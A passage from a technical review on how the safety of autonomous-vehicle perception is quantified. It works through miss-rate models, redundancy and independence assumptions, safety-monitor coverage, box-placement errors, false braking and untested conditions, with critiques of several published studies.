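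If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an accident probability of almost 2% over 9,100 hours, or a little more than a year of non-stop driving. If the car overlooks one in 2,000, the probability is about 8%.

These results depend mainly on the assumed chance that a miss leads to an accident. At about 160 hazards per hour, a car that overlooks one in 10,000 does so roughly every 62 hours, or 146 times in 9,100 hours. The accident probability stays below 2% only because the model assumes that roughly one overlooked hazard in 10,000 causes an accident, a figure the researchers had no data for. If 27% of overlooked hazards caused a collision, as in the motorway simulation, the car would crash about every 230 hours.

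Popov and colleagues also varied the average length of a miss from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety, because their model is designed so that the probability of an accident does not depend on how long the car overlooks the hazard. The result is therefore not evidence against the earlier findings on long gaps.

Reports of real crashes do not yet show how often a missed detection leads to a crash. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that several operators have reported missed detections, but that nobody has related these incidents to the amount of driving.

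### Hazards at intersections

Popov, Strigini and colleagues extended the model to eight driving states in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (June 2025). The states are defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between two, whether it is travelling above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it faces a hazard. A hazard is any situation in which the driver braked at 2 m/s² or more. The researchers used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads with complex intersections to estimate how often cars move between these states. An accident counts as serious above 15 m/s and as minor below.

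In the first group of calculations, the planner is perfect but the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000. Over 9,100 hours, the probability of a serious accident is 0.1%, and that of a minor one is 0.12%. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000 instead, both probabilities are about ten times smaller. The same probability of overlooking a hazard is most harmful in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through intersections, slow driving through them, and slow driving between them. The researchers suggest improving perception in that order.

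In the second group, perception is perfect but the planner can fail. With a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident is 1.2% and that of a minor one is just over 2%. When both perception and the planner can fail, the planner's failure rate almost entirely determines the result. Popov and colleagues conclude that the planner, including any software that monitors it, has the dominant influence on safety.

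That conclusion holds for the rates the researchers chose. In most of these calculations, an overlooked hazard leads to an accident only if the car detects it late and then fails to deal with it. They had no data on how often this happens. They describe the model as a tool for early design, used to divide the permitted failures among a vehicle's parts and to find out which numbers are worth measuring accurately. It serves that purpose even though its accident probabilities are not reliable predictions.

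### When errors and danger coincide

Multiplying an overall miss rate by the share of time in dangerous situations is correct only if misses are equally frequent in dangerous and harmless situations. Suppose they are r times as frequent in dangerous ones, which make up a share p of driving time. The true collision rate is then the calculated one multiplied by

r / (1 + p · (r − 1))

| Misses in dangerous situations | Correction if 20% of driving is dangerous | Correction if 0.1% is dangerous |
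|---|---|---|
| A tenth as frequent | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Equally frequent | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times as frequent | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 times as frequent | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| All misses are in dangerous situations | 5 | 1,000 |

For the motorway example, the assumption can understate the collision rate by at most a factor of five, which is less than the uncertainty from having only three misses. For rare situations, such as a child running into the road, the error can be far larger.

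Errors could plausibly go in either direction. Salay and colleagues give rain as a case where independence fails, because it makes the road slippery and also makes cars harder to see. They consider independence reasonable for lighting and left turns, since a car is no more likely to turn left in poor light. An error in the other direction can arise because a close object is more dangerous than a distant one but usually easier to detect. Popov and colleagues add that the hazards a car overlooks may differ in kind from those it detects, and may last longer.

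Oboril and colleagues could not test the assumption because their data on missed objects and their data on traffic situations come from different recordings. The drone footage of the motorways does not show what a detector in one of the cars would have missed. Measuring the miss rate directly in dangerous situations would solve this problem.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid the problem by counting obstacles instead of hours:

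expected collisions = P(the car hits an obstacle) · expected number of obstacles

The probability applies to an obstacle picked at random from the route, so it accounts for obstacles that appear in rain. The car in the example drives at a constant speed towards stationary obstacles and brakes when the estimated distance falls below a threshold. Each frame between that threshold and the last point where braking still helps is another chance to detect the obstacle.

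Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, needs 25 m to stop, and should brake when an obstacle is within 40 m. At ten frames per second, it has ten frames in which to detect the obstacle while it can still stop. If it misses the obstacle in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses all ten about once in 10 trillion obstacles. If the misses are completely dependent, it misses all ten once in 20 obstacles. With one obstacle every 10,000 km, the car would collide once every 10¹⁷ km if misses are independent and once every 200,000 km if they are completely dependent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues advise making the pessimistic assumption wherever there is not enough data to justify a milder one. Measuring how long misses last would narrow the range.

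### Separate limits for near and distant objects

A single limit on severe misses gives engineers no guidance on where the detector has to be most reliable. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, January 2025) derives a limit for each distance. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard for dangers that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken.

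The simulations started from car-following situations in HighD and tested what would happen if the rear car failed to detect the one ahead for a set time. A situation counts as dangerous if its simulation ends in a collision. This criterion is closer to the definition than a time-to-collision below five seconds. Dangerous situations were most common when the other vehicle was 25 to 50 m ahead.

The researchers then looked for the limits that would need the least testing while keeping the total rate below 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a target derived from US accident statistics. They required the limits to loosen with distance. The table shows five of the eight limits, for misses that last one second.

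| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | Equivalent to one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,800 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ | 640 hours |

For the same target, the earlier formula, with its factor of 0.199, would allow one severe miss in about 290,000 hours, regardless of the vehicle's distance. The two methods give roughly similar limits for nearby vehicles, but the new limits are hundreds of times looser for the most distant ones.

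Yu and colleagues criticise the earlier model for considering only misses, and add limits on the error in a detected object's position and speed. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h is about 110 m behind one travelling at 80 km/h. If its distance estimate is off by up to 17 m, the two collide with a speed difference of at most 50 km/h, which Yu and colleagues accept. This limit is lenient, since Oboril and colleagues class collisions above 30 km/h as severe.

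Their final test does not support their claim that a tracker can meet the limits. They improved the detections fed to a tracker and measured a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, which they say satisfies the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ for 25 to 50 m. The measured figure is already higher than the limit, and it is per frame, while the limit is per hour. At ten frames per second, the measured rate amounts to about five missed frames per hour, roughly 850,000 times the limit.

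### The probability of obeying a rule

A safety requirement can also be a rule about how the car must behave. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced a way to use a detector's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the car obeys such a rule. Their example is the car at the crosswalk described earlier, with the added rule that it must not stop anywhere before the crosswalk.

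These rules are in temporal logic, a notation that gives words such as "always" and "eventually" an exact meaning, so a program can check the rules. The road is divided into cells. In each cell, the detector reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing, with the probabilities from the confusion matrix. The car's controller then chooses the next cell and speed. These steps form a Markov chain, and standard software can calculate the probability that the car obeys all the rules.

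The same researchers refined the method in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) by using a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. Suppose a detector has a 70% chance of detecting a pedestrian at 20 m and a 90% chance at 5 m. A fast car has to detect the pedestrian at 20 m to slow down and again at 5 m to stop, so its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. A slow car needs only the second detection, so its chance is 90%. Using a single average rate of 80% would give 64% for the fast car and 80% for the slow car, which is too low for the slow car.

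They also count groups instead of individual pedestrians, since a car that stops for one person in a group also stops for the others. If three pedestrians are waiting together and the car detects each one independently with a probability of 60%, it detects at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, but all three with a probability of only 22%. Scoring the detector on every pedestrian would make the car look much less safe than it is.

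Misses in a group may not be independent. If all three pedestrians stand in the same shadow, the chance of detecting at least one could be as low as 60%. Counting by frame, as in the earlier nuScenes comparison, avoids the independence assumption. The argument also assumes that detecting one person is enough for the planner and that the group stays together. A car that steers around people needs the position of each one, and a missed pedestrian may be the first to step into the road.

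On nuScenes, with a camera detector trained on other data and no tracker, the probability of obeying the rules was only around 20%. At low speeds, using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled the probability. Counting groups instead of individuals also raised it. In every version, the probability fell as the car's speed increased, because the controller could not recover from late detections.

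A probability of 20% means that four in five approaches break a rule, but some of these may be early stops rather than collisions. However, Badithela and colleagues left false alarms out of their matrices, so the car in the calculation never stops for a pedestrian who isn't there. The chain also draws the detection result at each step independently of the last, so it underestimates the chance of several misses in a row.

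### From a crash target to a detector requirement

A safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, often contains claims about crashes and claims about detectors with nothing to connect them. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier template in which one claim limits crashes per million miles and another states that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. They propose an argument that links the two levels. For each hazard, it breaks down the probability of a crash caused by perception errors into three factors:

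P(crash) = P(crash, given the errors and the situation) · P(errors, given the situation) · P(situation)

The middle factor is the probability of errors given the dangerous situation, so the product is exact even if errors and situations aren't independent. "Errors" here means a pattern of errors long enough to be dangerous, such as the 14 missed frames in the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped one. The total is the sum of the results for all identified hazards, plus an allowance for unidentified ones.

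For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues cautiously set the first factor to 1. They had calculated the second as about 1 in 10,000. For the third, they assumed a stopped car at every intersection and one intersection every 500 m. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, the car moves 1.11 m per frame, so about 0.22% of frames mark the end of such an approach. The product is

1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

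This small probability applies to each frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, it corresponds to 0.008 collisions per hour, or one every 125 hours. The figure is meant as an upper limit, but it could be too low if misses persist from frame to frame.

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector's measured miss rate was no higher in these scenes (4.5%, compared with 5.2% elsewhere), but the researchers had only 67 crowded frames, so they had to allow for a true rate of up to 11%. If more testing brought this limit down to the 6.7% they used for ordinary scenes, the calculated time between collisions would rise from 125 to about 1,070 hours without any change to the detector.

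After retraining the detector, engineers have to measure its frame-level miss rates again, but they can keep the rest of the argument. The number of intersections does not change, and the limit stays at 14 missed frames as long as the car keeps the same speed, brakes and tracker.

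## Multiplying miss rates across redundant detectors and monitors

PointPillars on its own fell far short of human drivers, but Weast (2020) points out in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that no automated vehicle relies on a single sensor or algorithm. Engineers add a second detector, or a monitor that can brake the vehicle, and count on the two rarely failing together. If each detector misses an object with probability p, and the misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Two detectors that each miss 1% of objects would then both miss one in 10,000.

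The second detector also adds false alarms. If the vehicle brakes whenever either detector reports an object, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of scenes, the pair raises one in about 2%. A majority vote among three detectors avoids this increase because at least two must make the same error at once. If each detector's rate of misses or false alarms is p, the corresponding rate for the vote is about 3p², which is 0.03% in this example.

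### Separate sensors for separate errors

The best-known version of this argument comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In their paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of at most one accident caused by a sensing error in a billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. They propose three subsystems with different sensors and a majority vote. Their proof allows some dependence between any two subsystems:

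P(both miss) ≤ c · P(first misses) · P(second misses)

If the same holds for false alarms, and each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6·c·p². With c equal to 1, meeting the target requires a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The paper concludes that engineers can test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

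Mobileye now uses two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, and states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of their separate miss probabilities. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that each subsystem can drive a car alone, and that validating them takes tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions. In Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. However, both phones would lose their signal in the same tunnel. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, states that the errors of a majority vote shrink with the square of the error rate only if the failures are independent.

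Weast multiplies times instead of probabilities. If the camera system and the radar-lidar system each run for 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, Weast gives 100 million hours for the pair. This result depends on the unit of time, because the same calculation in minutes gives 6 billion hours. The calculation leaves out how long a failure lasts. If failures start at a rate λ in each system and last for a time τ, independent failures overlap at a rate of

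2 · λ² · τ

If two systems fail independently, each once per 10,000 hours, misses that last one second overlap once in 180 billion hours on average. Failures that last an hour, such as those caused by mud on a lens, overlap once in 50 million hours. Weast's figure is correct for failures that last half an hour.

Testing each subsystem separately can show that p is small, but to measure c, engineers have to run both on the same objects and count joint misses. If p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the misses are independent, joint misses occur only about once in 6 billion examples. The reduction in test data therefore depends on a physical argument for why the sensors should fail at different times.

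Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while the opposite is true of cameras. This is plausible, but their case for cameras and lidar is weaker. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. Fog and rain also weaken a lidar's signal (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*), and a weaker signal can cause misses.

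### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply the multiplication to a complete system for a freight train that runs with nobody on board at up to 120 km/h on the open rail network. The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. They allow up to 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

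The basic unit is a module with two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The complete system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

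Gleirscher and colleagues modelled the module as a Markov chain that includes faults in the sensors and the voter. These faults hardly affected the result, and the module's miss probability was essentially the product of its two channels' miss probabilities. They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggest that neither kind of channel misses fewer than 2% today. They also assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, once every 12 hours.

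| System | Probability of a miss | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which roughly matches one demand a day instead of two, but its final figure uses the correct rate of two. Two modules would still exceed the limit by a factor of two, while three would be below it by a factor of almost 300.

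The drawback is more frequent stops, because any of the six channels can halt the train. If each channel raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and no two coincided, the train would stop unnecessarily about once every 167 hours.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. Because a neural network's misses are not random hardware faults, they would certify the system under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products.

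### How much dependence the result can bear

If the misses of two channels have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

At a miss rate of 4%, a correlation of 0.1 between two detectors' misses raises the probability that both miss from 0.0016 to 0.0054. If the three modules were still independent, the complete system would have 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous misses per hour, which is within the limit.

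If the channels inside each module are not independent, the modules are unlikely to be independent either, even with different training and software, because all six channels use cameras pointed at the same track. Suppose one obstacle in 20 is hard to see, and each channel misses 31% of the hard obstacles and 2.6% of the others, with misses otherwise independent between channels. Each channel still misses about 4% overall, and the correlation between any two is 0.1. But all six miss the same obstacle about once in 23,000 obstacles, which gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, or 37 times the limit. Eckhardt and Lee proved in 1985 that even independently developed programs generally fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts if some inputs are harder than others.

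All six channels may miss the same obstacle, for example a grey object on grey ballast at dusk. With one obstacle every 12 hours, the permitted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to one missed obstacle in about 830,000. If that share of obstacles is invisible to all six channels, these misses alone reach the permitted rate, and a seventh camera channel with the same weakness would not help. By the rule of three, showing that the share is smaller takes 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. That is 30 million hours of testing, the same as for testing the complete system directly.

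Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect bad weather, either fog, because successive images are identical and show no shapes, or snow and sandstorms, which appear as random noise. The voter then reports a fault and the train stops. Their argument does not cover conditions that hide an obstacle without degrading the whole image, such as thin fog or a low sun.

### Tests for unknown obstacles and shared errors

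The study proposes two statistical tests to support its premises, but gives no results from either. The first is meant to find kinds of obstacle that a channel doesn't recognise. It is based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to complete a set of coupons. For 100 equally common coupons, the average is 519 draws.

The coupons in this test are classes of images. For the neural network, two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the output remains "obstacle". For the conventional program, they belong to the same class if they follow the same path through the code. Engineers draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every class has turned up, and repeat this many times to learn how many draws a full set usually takes. They then suppose there is one more kind of obstacle, which the channel misses,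 and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include it. If it doesn't turn up in that many draws, they conclude that the known classes are complete.

This test can reveal a fairly common blind spot, but for rare ones the rule of three limits it like any other random sample. About 3,000 images are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a blind spot that covers one obstacle in 1,000, but for one obstacle in 830,000 it again takes 2.5 million images. The test therefore does not avoid the enormous samples that direct counting needs, although Gleirscher and colleagues present it as a way to do so. It also cannot find an obstacle that is absent from the database.

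The test also fits poorly with the assumed miss rate. A channel that misses 4% of obstacles would leave about 120 of 3,000 images outside every class. The proposed rules require retraining the network if there are a "substantial number" of such images, so a network that passes should miss far fewer obstacles than the calculation assumes.

The second test compares how the two channels reach their results. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related by comparing observed counts with those expected under independence. If the sets are related, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the misses are independent too.

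A test of whether two channels rely on the same pixels could reject good channels, because both should rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Engineers could apply the same test to the misses instead, by counting the obstacles that both channels found, only one found, or neither found. With a correlation of 0.1, about 800 obstacles would give an 80% chance of detecting the dependence. But a shared blind spot of one obstacle in 830,000 creates a correlation of only 0.00003, and detecting that would take about nine billion obstacles. The test can detect strong dependence, but passing it does not show that the budget is safe.

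### How often cameras and lidar miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide the kind of data needed for Mobileye's argument. They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, separately on the nuScenes validation scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it. These counts allow a comparison of the joint miss rate with the product of the separate miss rates.

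| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.40 over all objects. Distance accounts for part of it, because distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect. Within 10 m, where misses are most dangerous, the correlation falls to 0.16, but joint misses are still 1.8 times as frequent as they would be if the misses were independent.

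A second sensor still helps a great deal. Within 10 m, adding the camera cuts the lidar detector's misses by a factor of three, though the factor would be five if the two sensors' misses were independent. The benefit varies with the type of object. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks.

The absolute figures are weak evidence about a production vehicle. They describe single frames, and a match required an overlap of at least 0.3, so some of the camera's misses were probably objects it detected but located inaccurately. The data also do not separate the effects of weather or lighting, which are the most obvious source of further joint misses because they affect a whole scene at once.

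In Mobileye's formula, c is about 1.5 overall and 1.8 within 10 m. These low values offer little reassurance, because c cannot be large when each detector misses so many objects. Within 10 m, it could not exceed 5.3 even if the camera missed every object that the lidar missed. If the correlation of 0.16 also held for two subsystems that each miss 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of objects, c would be about 12,000. The correlation may well change as detectors improve, so a value measured on weak detectors may not hold for strong ones.

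Combining detectors that share a sensor probably helps even less. When Boschmann and colleagues combined four detectors that all used the same lidar data, average precision rose by 3.0 percentage points for cars over the best single detector, but by only 0.1 points for pedestrians. They suspect that the bounding boxes of small objects were harder to match between detectors. These results are indirect evidence, because average precision does not measure joint misses.

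Separate sensors can also share causes of failure other than weather. Possenti and colleagues reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and warn that methods for combining sensors often assume that each sensor degrades independently. This assumption fails for some software faults and for combinations of faults. Heat, for example, can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. They found no systematic catalogue of how different faults interact. They have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data in bursts, which would let engineers measure joint misses without waiting for rare faults.

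### A monitor's coverage depends on what it monitors

Engineers can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the second detector only on objects that the first one misses. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector found 60% of all objects, but only 42% of those that the camera missed. With this lower figure, multiplication is exact:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · (1 − share of those misses that the second detects)

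Safety monitors use the same formula. A monitor watches the main driving software and brakes if a collision is imminent. Its coverage is the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents the accident, so

accident rate = hazard rate of the main system · (1 − coverage)

This is attractive to developers who often retrain the main system, because they could measure the coverage of an unchanging monitor once and then test only how many hazards each new version creates.

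Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage stays the same as the network it monitors is trained further. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The monitor used lidar and conventional software. Each version first drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, and every trip ended in a crash or at the destination. The researchers then replayed every trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

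| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove better than version 2, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when neither used the monitor, and 18% more when both did. An engineer who reused the monitor's coverage measured with version 2 would expect version 5 to have 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over four traffic conditions. That estimate is 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

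Coverage is an average over the hazards that the main system creates, and training changes the mix of hazards. Suppose a monitor prevents 95% of easy crashes, such as driving straight at a parked car, and 10% of hard ones, such as hitting a car that cuts in from the side. An early version of the main system creates 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones. Coverage is 78%, and 22 crashes remain on average. Further training reduces the easy hazards to 10 and leaves the hard ones at 20. Coverage drops to 38%, although the vehicle is safer, with 18.5 crashes remaining. If training also raises the hard hazards to 30, the total falls from 100 hazards to 40, but the remaining crashes rise from 22 to 27.5.

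Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real vehicle. The fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, but the small difference in crashes in normal traffic may be chance. They conclude that engineers have to test the main system and the monitor together after every change, which removes most of the expected saving. A retrained detector backed up by an unchanged one has the same problem, because retraining changes which objects the first detector leaves for the second to find.

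Adding a second monitor can make a system less safe. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) simulates a train in a shunting yard that uses a neural network to read signals. The first monitor, a safety shield, uses the known positions of the signals to ignore detections anywhere else, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one. The second monitor uses conventional image processing to check each detected signal for the expected shapes, and rejects it if they are missing.

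With the shield alone, 82.8% of 500 simulated runs were safe. Adding the second monitor eliminated all false detections, but only 63.0% of runs were safe because the monitor also rejected correct detections of stop signals. In some runs, the network first correctly read a signal as permission to proceed, which satisfied the shield. When the signal then changed to stop, the second monitor rejected the new detection and the train drove past it. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the second check, 80.4% of runs were safe, about the same as with the shield alone.

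## Hazards that a detection rate leaves out

A car can detect every labelled object in a test and still cause a crash. It may place an object's bounding box too far away, brake for something that does not exist, encounter conditions or objects that the test did not contain, or perceive everything correctly and then make a bad decision.

### Occupied space that looks free

A planner treats the space outside the reported boxes as free. If a box is too small or too far away, part of the real object lies in that space, but the object still counts as detected if the match is close enough. With an IoU limit of 0.7, a box of the right size for a 4.5 m car can be up to 0.79 m too far away along the car's length. With the nuScenes distance limit of 2 m, it can be 1.9 m too far away. A planner set to stop 1.5 m behind the reported car would then hit the real one.

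Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, set two conditions for a safe detection. Seen from the ego vehicle, the box must cover the whole object, and it must not be farther away than the object. To measure how far a box falls short, they use intersection over ground truth (IoGT), which divides the overlap by the size of the real object's box alone:

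IoGT = |D ∩ G| / |G|

They calculate it once in the camera's view and once from above. They multiply the value from above by a distance ratio, capped at 1, which is the distance to the real object's nearest corner divided by the distance to the reported box's nearest corner. The final score is either the average or the product of the values from the two views.

The table shows the view from above for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide that is 20 m ahead.

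| Detector's box | IoU | IoGT | Distance ratio | Score from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 0.7 m too far away | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Right size, 0.7 m too near | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 6 m × 2.4 m, centred on the car | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An IoU limit of 0.7 accepts the box that is too far away and the one that is too near but counts the large box as a miss, although only the first makes the car seem farther away than it is. Under IoGT, the large box is no longer a miss. But the other two boxes get nearly the same score, because Liao and colleagues simplified the calculation from above to require that the reported box contain the whole object, including its far end.

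They scored several camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes and found that the more accurate detectors were not always safer by this measure. They also retrained a camera detector, FCOS3D, with a training objective that gave IoGT a weight of 0.2 and ordinary accuracy 0.8. On a small part of nuScenes, the retrained detector was about as accurate as the original design and had much higher safety scores. Fine-tuning on simulated parking scenes gave a similar result.

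The higher score is unsurprising because the training objective and the score both contain IoGT. Liao and colleagues leave open whether the change makes a whole vehicle safer. Their score also assumes one reported box for every real object, so it does not cover misses, and a detector that put every box directly in front of the vehicle would get a perfect score. Engineers therefore need to use the score alongside the detection rate and precision.

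A simpler remedy is to enlarge every box before the planner receives it. Engineers can choose the margin from measured errors, for example one that would have covered 99% of the objects in a test. Larger boxes leave less space to drive through. If two parked cars are 3 m apart and the software adds 0.6 m to each, a vehicle 2 m wide will no longer drive between them.

### Braking for nothing

False alarms do not enter the detection rate at all. The danger they create is usually behind the car, where another driver may be following too closely to stop. Yu and colleagues describe this chain of events in the terms of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. Heavy rain (the triggering condition) makes the sensors report an object that does not exist, and the car brakes hard. This becomes a hazardous event if a vehicle is close behind, and it causes harm if that vehicle's driver cannot avoid the collision.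 The rate of serious harm is then

rate of false emergency stops · P(vehicle close behind) · P(collision not avoided) · P(serious harm)

Suppose a car makes one false emergency stop every 1,000 hours, another vehicle is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those cases, and 2% of the collisions cause serious harm. False stops would then cause serious harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within Yu and colleagues' target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole vehicle. With one false stop every 100 hours, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the target even if the detector never misses anything.

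Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in October 2021 because a software update had caused false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. According to Tesla's recall report, a communication fault between two chips made the vision software output wrong speeds for other vehicles. Those vehicles were real, so the fault could have caused this braking without lowering the detection rate or precision.

The best remedy is a separate hourly limit on needless braking, which counts towards the same total risk as misses. Engineers have to measure needless braking over ordinary driving, including long stretches of empty road, because a test set of scenes with many road users offers few chances to brake needlessly. Braking gently while the evidence is weak also helps, since it gives the driver behind more time to react.

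### Conditions and objects outside the test

If a test contains no snow, snow has no effect on the measured detection rate. This is a failure of the premise that the test sample represents the road. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort such changes by what is new about them:

- In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, for example because of fog, darkness or a faulty sensor.
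- In a semantic shift, the thing itself is unusual for its class, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images came from summer.
- A novelty belongs to no class the network knows. A dog is a novelty to a network trained on the Cityscapes street images, which have no class for dogs.

Removing noise from the image or switching to a backup sensor can help with a covariate shift but not with a semantic shift. The network has no correct label for a novel object, so the vehicle needs a safe reaction that does not depend on identifying the object.

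In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, published tests of pedestrian emergency braking in the dark. Two of the three car models hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the third hit it once. The two weaker systems had particular trouble with reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, which help human drivers see a person. The tests measured braking, so they do not show whether detection or a later step failed.

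Waymo recalled driverless cars after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. Nobody was injured. The filing gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to detect the barriers. Either way, a detection rate from nuScenes would not have revealed this hazard, because none of the ten classes it uses to score detectors covers a chain across an entrance.

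One remedy is to keep the vehicle out of untested conditions. The earlier formula from Kläs and colleagues assumes that a component always fails outside the tested conditions. Under this formula, a detector that misses 0.2% of objects in tested conditions and spends 1% of its time outside them has a miss probability of at most 1.2%. Halving the miss rate lowers this bound only to 1.1%, while halving the time in untested conditions lowers it to 0.7%.

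### Monitoring perception while driving

A vehicle can stay out of untested conditions only if it can detect when it has entered them. Detecting this is one task of run-time monitors, which check for signs that the perception software has become unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish monitors built into the network from separate ones, which examine the network's input, internal values or output. An input monitor might compare each image with the training data, while an output monitor might check for physically impossible detections.

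Much of the research on such monitors is about recognising unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues object that an image's familiarity does not determine whether it is dangerous. A detector may easily find a truck in snow but miss a child on a sunny street that resembles thousands in its training data. Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by how many of the network's wrong outputs it catches. A monitor that checks only the boxes the detector reports cannot catch an object the detector missed completely.

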